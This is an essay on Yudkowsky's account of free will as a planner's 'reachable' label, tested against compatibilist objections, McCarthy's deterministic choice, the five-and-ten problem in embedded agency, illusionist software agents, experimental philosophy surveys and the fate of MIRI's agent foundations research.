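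The conflict between free will and determinism comes from labelling the same actions both reachable and impossible. Somebody hears that physics is deterministic and takes it to mean that all actions except one are impossible, but their planning procedure has already had to label those actions reachable. Both labels feel like facts about the world, as the mind's representations do, so the person seems to perceive several open futures and to learn from physics that there is only one.

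A planner with two actions, two outcomes and a fixed preference is enough to show why the first label is unavoidable:

```
result = { stay_out: toddler_lost,  go_in: toddler_saved }
value  = { toddler_lost: 0,  toddler_saved: 1 }
reachable = { }

for each action in [stay_out, go_in]:
    suppose the output is this action
    reachable[action] = result[action]

return the action in reachable whose outcome has the highest value
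```

On the first pass through the loop, the planner records that staying out means losing the toddler, and on the second, that going in means saving the toddler. It then compares 0 with 1 and returns `go_in`. It will do so on every run, as anyone who reads the code can predict. Yet to reach that answer, the planner must go through a stage where both actions are on the list and it hasn't compared them yet.

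A programmer could replace the planner with the single line `return go_in`, and the output would be the same until something changed. If going in no longer led to a rescue, the planner would compare the outcomes again, while the single line would still send somebody into the fire. Yudkowsky compares minds that work like the single line to tape recorders. The planner's "suppose" is harmless because it only looks up a result in a table, but a program able to predict its own output would need something subtler.

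"I could stay out" means that `stay_out` is in `reachable`. This can be true even though the program will never return `stay_out`, because being on the list doesn't make an action the output. "I could stay out *if I wanted*" means that the planner would return `stay_out` if the two values were swapped and it ran again. Yudkowsky accepts the odd-sounding consequence that a character he calls NonSuicidalGuy could jump off the cliff, even though it is impossible that he will hit the ground. He also describes a second sense of "could", which means only that something has some probability. In this sense, a person could have a heart attack at any time, though not at any time they wanted to.

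This explanation improves on the two networks in the falling-tree case because the planner can't work without the troublesome label. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson commented that a person's internal procedure may never list many of the things the person could do. "I could" must therefore cover what the search would list if it got that far, as well as what it has listed. Another commenter objected, as readers had about the coin, that uncertainty in the mind doesn't rule out indeterminism in the world. This counts against Yudkowsky's unqualified statement that possibility is in the mind, but his explanation of the feeling needs only the weaker claim that physics doesn't have to be random about whatever a person has yet to decide.

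### Being unable to want to

A reader signing as Robin Z, who had taken a university course on free will, told Yudkowsky that his position was almost exactly classical compatibilism. The resemblance is closest in the phrase "if I wanted". G. E. Moore suggested in his *Ethics* (1912) that "I could have done otherwise" may mean only "I would have done otherwise if I had chosen to". Philosophers call this the conditional analysis of ability.

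Roderick Chisholm replied in the 1960s that the "if" sentence can be true of somebody who couldn't have chosen otherwise, and who therefore couldn't have *done* otherwise. In an example Keith Lehrer gave in 1968, a man is offered a bowl of round red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but they remind him of drops of blood, and his horror of them is so strong that he is unable to choose one.

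Yudkowsky's NonSuicidalGuy is in the same position as the man with the sweets. The planner lists jumping as reachable, but the man's mind is built so that he will never choose it. Chisholm would say he therefore can't jump, at least if nothing could have led him to choose it, whereas Yudkowsky says he could jump.

Whether this matters depends on what the planner is meant to explain. If it explains only the feeling, Lehrer's case doesn't count against it, but raises an empirical question about whether a person with such a phobia feels able to take a sweet. If so, the feeling is mistaken and the planner explains the mistake. If not, human planners don't start by labelling every action reachable, and the model needs a step that removes some of them. But Yudkowsky also calls his reading the "proper cashing-out" of "could", and he tells readers that they may truly say "I could". That is a claim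 about ability, so Lehrer's counterexample applies to it.

A commenter called poke made a related complaint. Someone ignorant of celestial mechanics might claim that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit at any time. After learning the subject, the same person could still insist that Mars could be anywhere if it wanted to, which means only that Mars would be elsewhere if it were different. One reply is that the planner, unlike Mars, contains a table of values that its output depends on, so it makes sense to change the values and run the planner again.

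### Four intuitions about the source of a decision

Some philosophers hold that being able to choose among reachable actions is not enough for freedom, and that a person must also be the *ultimate* source of the decision. In *The Ultimate Source* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines that you run into a burning orphanage, and that you would not have done so if your parents hadn't taught you to help people. He then asks whether your parents made the decision. He answers that a different upbringing would have produced a different person, and that if it had somehow produced the same brain, that brain would have done the same thing. His main answer is that no event has a single true cause. Kennedy's assassination, for example, also depended on no large asteroid landing on Oswald first.

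He also explains why people believe in an extra chooser. You notice that your empathy for the child didn't force you to go in, since you would have stayed out if you had needed to prevent a nuclear war next door. The same holds for each of your other motives. It then seems that something else must have decided which motive you would act on. The table sets out this intuition and three others.

| Intuition | Process said to produce it | Error |
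|---|---|---|
| I can take any of several actions, so physics can't have fixed which one I take. | The planner labels every action reachable before it compares them. | Taking a label used in the search for a fact about physics. |
| A decision has one true source, so if the past determined it, I did not. | A mental diagram shows the past and the present self as rival causes. | Events have many causes, and the past acts through the present self. |
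| No motive that I can see decides the matter alone, so something further must. | The person inspects motives one at a time and finds each of them insufficient. | All the motives together, and the way they combine, can decide it. |
| I could override any motive I look at, so "I" must be that further thing. | While attention rests on one motive, the rest of the mind does the looking, and overriding appears as a reachable option. | The part that looks and overrides belongs to the same person and has causes too. |

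The second row is the weakest because Yudkowsky doesn't explain why a mind would expect a single true source, though he says the idea sounds odd to anyone who has worked with causal diagrams. The third and fourth rows describe steps that most people can notice themselves taking, but he reports no experiment testing this.

*The Ultimate Source* uses Brennan, a character in Yudkowsky's fiction, to show what being the ultimate source would involve. As the author, Yudkowsky can decide Brennan's actions, character and entire past, but his own past shaped what he wanted to write. An ultimate source would have to write its own life without already having been influenced by it. Even a woman who travelled back in time, built herself out of atoms and supervised her own childhood wouldn't be an ultimate source, because she would already have had that childhood when she built herself.

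Yudkowsky asks when people feel free, whereas philosophers usually conclude either that nobody has free will or that it requires less than it seems to. He answers that people feel free when they believe they could carry out each of several actions without interference, don't yet know which one they will take, and are judging the consequences by their emotions and morals. The feeling can be absent in a jail cell, or when one option is so overwhelming that the person never feels any doubt. On this reading, the feeling of freedom is usually accurate. Yudkowsky says he seldom uses the phrase "free will" in conversation, because other people don't know his redefinition.

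### Werking's objection

The comparison with an author probably came from a draft paper by Kip Werking, who disagreed with Yudkowsky in the comments. Werking wrote that nobody had ever doubted that people have the sort of local control Yudkowsky describes. He said that people since the Greeks had been disturbed by the thought that circumstances outside their control fixed their whole lives before they were born, and that "free will" was their name for whatever would protect them from this. He imagined a man whom an alien created five seconds ago with a desire to pick up an apple, and who picks it up because he wants to. Werking thought that this would terrify most people and that hardly any of them would call it free will.

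Yudkowsky had discussed a similar case two days earlier in *Causality and Moral Responsibility*. He argued that if an alien had created Lenin knowing that he would enslave millions, Lenin would still be exactly as much of a jerk, and the alien would be a bigger one. Similarly, a calculator still adds even though somebody designed it to. A commenter warned that compatibilists usually try to distinguish manipulation from ordinary determinism, and that people who treat the two alike are usually incompatibilists, who see the similarity as a reason to doubt responsibility in both cases.

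Yudkowsky told Werking that he was glad to have reached a result that "added up to normality". He said that someone who wanted the apple without any doubt might not feel free at all, and that people are right to fear the alien more than physics, because an alien may have further plans for them. He also objected to the word "before" in the claim that lives are fixed before birth. The whole history of the universe is simply there when seen from outside time, he argued, but within time the future comes after the present and results from people's decisions. Werking answered that "fixed" has two meanings, and that he meant only that the future *is* fixed, given the laws of nature and the initial state, not that it passed from open to fixed at some early date. Yudkowsky replied that the laws of physics work equally well in reverse, so it would make as much sense to say that the past is fixed fifty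 years after his birth.

That reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of his account. The argument that the present screens off the past depends on causes running from earlier to later. If they do, the circumstances of Werking's birth helped make him what he is, and nothing he does now can affect them. Werking's worry depends only on this difference between past and future. Screening off doesn't remove the worry, because it means only that the past acts through the person, and Werking never denied that people choose.

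The two men also disagreed about what people fear when they fear that they lack free will. Yudkowsky maintained that it isn't the truth about determinism. His most likely candidates are the book in which the outcome is already written, from 1997, and the Determinator. Werking replied that nobody worries that his comment would go on typing itself if he left to take a shower. He called the question empirical and wanted large surveys of how people use the term "free will". He didn't think anybody had the data yet.

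## Tests of the solutions by programs, experiments and readers (2008 to 2026)

Werking asked for surveys, which would be one way to test Yudkowsky's account of free will. Yudkowsky's own standard suggests two more tests, writing the program and checking whether readers stay dissatisfied. Writing the program has the longest history, because a pioneer of artificial intelligence published something very like Yudkowsky's planner three years before Yudkowsky did.

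### Choice in a deterministic machine

John McCarthy pioneered this work in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005), which splits the process of acting into two parts. The first determines which actions are available and what each would lead to. The second selects the action with the preferred result and carries it out.

In his notation, Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if somebody does action a in situation s. This function says nothing about which action will occur, so on its own it describes a future with branches. A second formula removes the branches:

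Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = a1 if the actor prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and otherwise a2

McCarthy adds another formula, under which the chosen action occurs. His example is "greedy John", who always prefers having more money. Action A1 would leave him with $2 million and A2 with $1 million, so it follows that he does A1. The part of the theory that lists John's options leaves his future open, but the full theory determines what he does. McCarthy thinks people have the sensation of free will because they can inspect the stage at which their options are listed.

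McCarthy counts chess programs as having free will in this sense, though they aren't conscious of it. A tic-tac-toe program that compares moves also has it, but a program that makes exactly the same moves by looking up each position in a table does not. So the criterion concerns a system's structure, not its behaviour, as does Yudkowsky's distinction between planners and tape recorders. *7 McCarthy Papers in 7ish Weeks #5 & #6* (2012), a programmer's blog post, took up the tic-tac-toe case as an exercise. Hadley, in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, argues that no conceivable test could tell an indeterministic agent from a complicated automaton. He may be right, but McCarthy's question is how to tell one kind of automaton from another, and he believed that experiments could help answer it.

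He proposed an experiment for apes. An ape moves a lever that pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or the right, and six baffles then deflect it either to the ape or to a rival. The baffles have 64 settings. If the ape trains on 32 of them and then succeeds on the other 32 without further trial and error, it is probably following the prize in its mind rather than applying a learned rule. This would show whether apes compare consequences, but not whether comparing consequences is what makes people feel free.

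McCarthy differs from Yudkowsky over actions that a person never seriously considers. People often discard options with obviously bad consequences before they compare the rest, and McCarthy says that a person can do only the actions that remain. He notes that people say they could do a discarded action, but really can't. In this sense, Lehrer's man with the horror of red sweets can't take one. Yudkowsky's "could" is closer to an older definition in artificial intelligence, under which what a machine can do depends only on its position in the world, not on its internal workings.

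### Five dollars or ten

In McCarthy's example, the programmer supplies the results of both actions, so John never has to work out what would follow from an action he isn't going to take. The planner in Yudkowsky's account has the same advantage. But Demski and Garrabrant, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a machine could go badly wrong if it knew its own program and had to derive the results of its actions from a description of a world containing itself.

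Their example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It has the source code of the whole situation, its own included. It searches for a proof of a sentence of this form, where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10:

(if I take the five, I get x) and (if I take the ten, I get y)

The agent takes the five if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and the ten if its time runs out. With enough time to search, it always takes the five. One would expect the search to fail, since the world pays out whichever bill the agent takes.

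The trouble comes from the sentence "If I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0" (P).

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will find it.
2. Because 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
3. It receives 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the ten. In standard logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
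5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this much by examining the code.

The last step uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system of arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P", it can prove P itself. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the five. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a use of the same theorem with a better outcome. If two programs each cooperate only on finding a proof that the other will cooperate, Löb's theorem guarantees that they cooperate rather than wait for each other forever.

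The agent's logic contains no error. "If I take the ten, I get 0" is true, but only because the agent chooses not to take the ten, so thinking for longer won't help.

Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. The agent could accept any proof about the results of its actions and look for short ones first. It would then take the ten in this simple world, but misleading proofs can also be short, and the agent would find them first when the world is harder to predict. The agent could use probabilities instead, but the probability of a result B given an action A is P(A and B) / P(A), which is 0/0 if the agent is certain that it won't do A.

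A little uncertainty gives the fraction a meaning, but the result can still be unreasonable. Suppose an agent always takes the left path unless a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. It would then expect going right to end badly, whatever was on the right-hand path. The agent could also force itself to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It would then learn from experience, but a single unpredictable act can have different results from a habit. For example, a security guard who steals on a random impulse may get away with it, but an employer who is a good judge of character would never hire a habitual thief.

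This bears on the planner's instruction "suppose the output is this action". The planner avoids this problem because someone outside it has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and has written down how everything else responds to the agent. Demski and Garrabrant consider the reply that counterfactuals are subjective and that agents invent them, which is close to Yudkowsky's view of possibility. They answer that this "doesn't dissolve the mystery", because intelligent agents do *something* when they make decisions, as when people take the ten without difficulty, and we don't know what it is.

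Yudkowsky's account therefore has a gap by his own standard, which demands steps that are not themselves confusing. But I don't think the gap affects his explanation of the feeling.

A person hesitating over a decision isn't searching for proofs about their own source code, and even the simplest planner has to list both actions. The missing piece is an account of how a mind that knows itself predicts the result of each action correctly.

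Nobody seems to have settled the matter since. *5-and-10*, a wiki entry last edited in March 2026, offers no solution and notes that an algorithm's vulnerability depends on what it may deduce about itself. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* includes the diagnosis that the bug appears because designers use the logician's "if" instead of the "if" of "what would happen if", and that it isn't especially hard to avoid. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* similarly proposes that an agent shouldn't infer an option's value from having chosen it.

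*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory in which agents are part of the world they predict and judge an action by conditioning on it. This works only while the agent gives every action nonzero probability, so Demski and Garrabrant's doubts about uncertainty apply. The deflationary diagnosis is probably right about the bug. An agent that takes the ten is easy to write, but it is harder to say in general which suppositions are right, especially when the world also contains copies of the agent that will make the same choice.

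### A program with a puzzle of its own

To meet Yudkowsky's standard, a program must be puzzled about choosing, and a program can choose well without being puzzled. The nearest attempt concerns consciousness. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes a program that Buck Shlegeris wrote to test illusionism, the view that consciousness as people usually conceive of it is an illusion that needs explaining.

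The program "experiences" colours, each of which is a number from 0 to 255. It stores the numbers in memory, but passes only the differences between them to the automatic theorem prover that does its reasoning. It answers correctly when asked whether the first colour was more like the second or the third, but reports that the answer is unknown when asked whether the fourth colour was number 20. It concludes that each colour has some definite quality that it can't put into words, and that another agent's colours might be systematically swapped with its own, since all the differences would stay the same. It derives the claim that nobody can be mistaken about their own experiences from a separate set of assumptions about what an experience is.

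These are recognisable philosophical intuitions, and anyone can inspect the code that produces them, but the program's output doesn't reproduce the unease people feel about them. Shlegeris found that the logic he was using couldn't express a belief that someone holds by default and gives up after hearing an argument, which is how he thinks most people respond to the puzzle about swapped colours. Muehlhauser had guessed that programming a proposed mechanism would clarify it in an interesting way about 20% of the time, and he lowered that estimate. Much of the code served only to run the theorem prover, and he came to think that a convincing version would need an explanation too long for most people to read. He and Shlegeris did not continue the work.

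*A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (Blum and Blum, 2022) describes the closest counterpart for free will, a design called the "Conscious Turing Machine". At each clock tick, many processors compete to place a small piece of information on a single stage, which broadcasts the winner to all of them. These broadcasts are the machine's conscious thoughts. Faced with a chess position, the machine broadcasts that it has a choice of moves, then questions about where each would lead, and finally a decision. It has no record of most of the competition, so a decision can seem to come from nowhere.

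Blum and Blum define free will as the ability to violate physics, which nothing has. They define the *feeling* of free will as the conscious thinking their machine does while working out which option is best. They think this feeling comes from recognising that there are choices and that choosing takes further computation, and they reject the physicist Seth Lloyd's suggestion that it comes from being unable to predict one's own decision. Their account is very close to Yudkowsky's planner and makes the role of time clearer, but their machine believes in its own free will without finding determinism troubling.

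To be confused in the way people are, a program would also have to conclude from determinism that only one of its options is possible, while still believing that the others are possible. A theorem prover like Shlegeris's would handle this badly, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement. Neither design includes a mechanism for holding both beliefs and feeling uneasy about it, as people do.

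### Do people think their decisions make no difference?

Experimental philosophers, who study intuitions by asking ordinary people questions, have tested an idea much like the one in Yudkowsky's diagram, which shows "Me" and "Physics" as rival causes.

Early studies mostly suggested that people find determinism compatible with responsibility. In one, participants imagined a supercomputer that could predict human behaviour accurately. Later studies described a deterministic universe in more abstract terms, and participants tended to deny that anyone in it was morally responsible. Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray proposed that these participants had mistaken determinism for "bypassing", in which events unfold without people's thoughts affecting what they do.

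To test this, Nahmias and Murray asked participants about free will and responsibility in a deterministic universe, and whether people's beliefs, wants and decisions there affected their actions. Participants who denied responsibility tended to say that decisions had no effect, which determinism doesn't imply. Nahmias and Murray used a statistical method called mediation analysis to argue that this belief led participants to deny responsibility.

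Other experimental philosophers replied that the order runs the other way. On their reading, people first judge that determinism rules out freedom, and then conclude that decisions would do nothing. Somebody who thinks that a real decision must be undetermined might well say that decisions have no effect in a deterministic universe, because it wouldn't contain any. The two proposals are:

- description of the universe → "decisions have no effect" → "nobody is responsible"
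- description of the universe → "nobody is responsible" → "decisions have no effect"

Both models predict that participants' answers about decisions and responsibility will be correlated. If the first is right, the description a participant read won't help predict their view of responsibility once you know their view of decisions; if the second is right, it won't help predict their view of decisions once you know their view of responsibility. In practice, a few questionnaire ratings measure a belief only roughly, so neither pattern will appear cleanly, and the choice between the models is less certain than the correlation.

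Two later preregistered studies looked at several ways people misunderstand determinism, including bypassing and fatalism, and the researchers found the results alarming. Some researchers have concluded that people have no firm grasp of determinism, and that surveys of this kind can't show whether ordinary people are incompatibilists. That would be a problem for philosophers who appeal to common sense, but it matters less to Yudkowsky, because he set out to explain a confusion and would expect surveys to find one.

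The most recent contribution, The Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, which drew comments in May 2025, objects to treating such answers as mistakes. Participants seem to think that determinism is incompatible even with craving ice cream, resisting the craving and not buying any. According to the post, the most natural interpretation is that people are extreme incompatibilists about ordinary agency, and researchers should study why people see agency this way instead of rewording the questions to get more respectable answers. But a deterministic universe can contain somebody who resists ice cream. If people deny this, they are picturing the self as something that determinism pushes aside, as Yudkowsky described. The experiments support his claim that people picture the self this way, but leave open whether the picture causes their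 incompatibilism or results from it.

The philosopher Boris Kment instead traces the impression that nobody is free to the way people think about ultimate explanations. If you keep asking why someone acted as they did, you eventually reach causes outside the person, whether or not chance plays a part. This impression doesn't depend on confusing determinism with bypassing, so correcting that confusion wouldn't remove it. It is also much closer to what Werking said had disturbed people since the Greeks. Kment and Yudkowsky may each be right about different people, or about the same person at different stages of the argument. None of the surveys tests the idea of the planner, that people feel free because they have put several actions on a list.

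### Two readers

Some readers report that the essays worked. Reducing Suffering's *Why free will is not an illusion* describes how its author read them in the summer of 2008, tried at first to fit them into an existing framework, and then realised that the framework didn't make sense. In hindsight the issue seemed as obvious as sixth-grade mathematics.

A LessWrong writer had a more complicated experience in 2026. The writer first published a defence of free will against the author Sam Harris, who considers it an illusion. Harris asks his audience to think of a film and notice that the titles simply appear in their minds. The writer tried this and wrote down the steps: recall some titles, imagine giving each as the answer, see how well it suits, and settle on one. The sense that "I could have picked another" came from having gone through the alternatives. It meant that different reasons would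 have led to a different choice, not that the same brain in the same state might have chosen differently. The essay cites Yudkowsky's slogan that you are physics.

The writer then published a rebuttal of this defence, imagining a college freshman who is shown photographs of his future: the accounting degree, the job, the wife and two children, the house in Texas. The writer argued that the freshman would lose his sense of an open future, although his future is no more determined than it was five minutes earlier. Commenters answered that he could react to the photographs by living differently, so they could be accurate only if he didn't, and the writer agreed that this was a real weakness. In any case, Yudkowsky's account predicts the loss, since he says that people feel free only while they don't yet know what they will do. The writer objects that a feeling that depends on ignorance seems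 a poor basis for a defence of free will.

The rebuttal's other worries are about what people deserve. If a murderer doesn't deserve hatred because he didn't choose his genes or upbringing, a saint doesn't seem to deserve love either. And if punishment is only for preventing future harm, there may be no reason to punish a woman who has killed her children when she can't have any more and only one police officer knows about the crime. The writer found that conclusion monstrous, but wasn't sure what to put in its place.

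At the end, the writer still accepted compatibilism and no longer seemed puzzled about how a determined person can have options. The writer was still dissatisfied about blame and love, and nothing in the planner addresses what anyone deserves. The essays show that someone can accept the explanation of "could" and still think a large part of the free will problem remains, though one person's essays can't show how common this is.

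### The method and the programme

Yudkowsky regarded free will as a model for other questions. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, he challenged a defender of academic philosophy to name one question that philosophers had dissolved into a cognitive algorithm. A commenter suggested Sarah-Jane Leslie's work on sentences such as "Tigers eat people", which seems true even though most tigers don't eat people. Leslie explains such sentences with evidence from cognitive science.

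MIRI's research was a much larger test. Its agent foundations team worked on problems such as how an agent should make decisions when it is part of the world, how to handle uncertainty about mathematics, and how to specify human values formally. A former MIRI researcher who had worked on these problems later judged the agenda a clear failure. The team had made some progress, including a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them, but its work was far from finished when MIRI disbanded the team, and few people elsewhere were continuing it. The researcher left open whether the starting philosophy was wrong, or was mostly right and recruiting a small group of mathematically gifted people was the wrong way to complete it.

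One commenter objected that executable philosophy had made Yudkowsky's reasoning unusually good, and cited the solution to free will as a great example. The commenter argued that MIRI had wanted to build safe artificial intelligence, not to solve philosophy for its own sake, so it was unclear in what sense the method had failed. The former researcher replied that MIRI's research topics *were* philosophical problems and that the institute would have had to solve many more of them. Another commenter thought it strange to give up on a project as old as reductionism because one institute hadn't completed it in about ten years.

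The researcher's and the first commenter's claims can both be true. The commenter claimed that the method can explain why a particular question confuses people, and free will is reasonable evidence for that. The researcher claimed that a programme built on the method didn't produce the theories it needed, and a good explanation of the feeling of freedom doesn't count against that. Yudkowsky's answer on free will came soon enough to meet his own demand for speed, but the five-and-ten problem still had no agreed solution when the team that had worked on it was gone.
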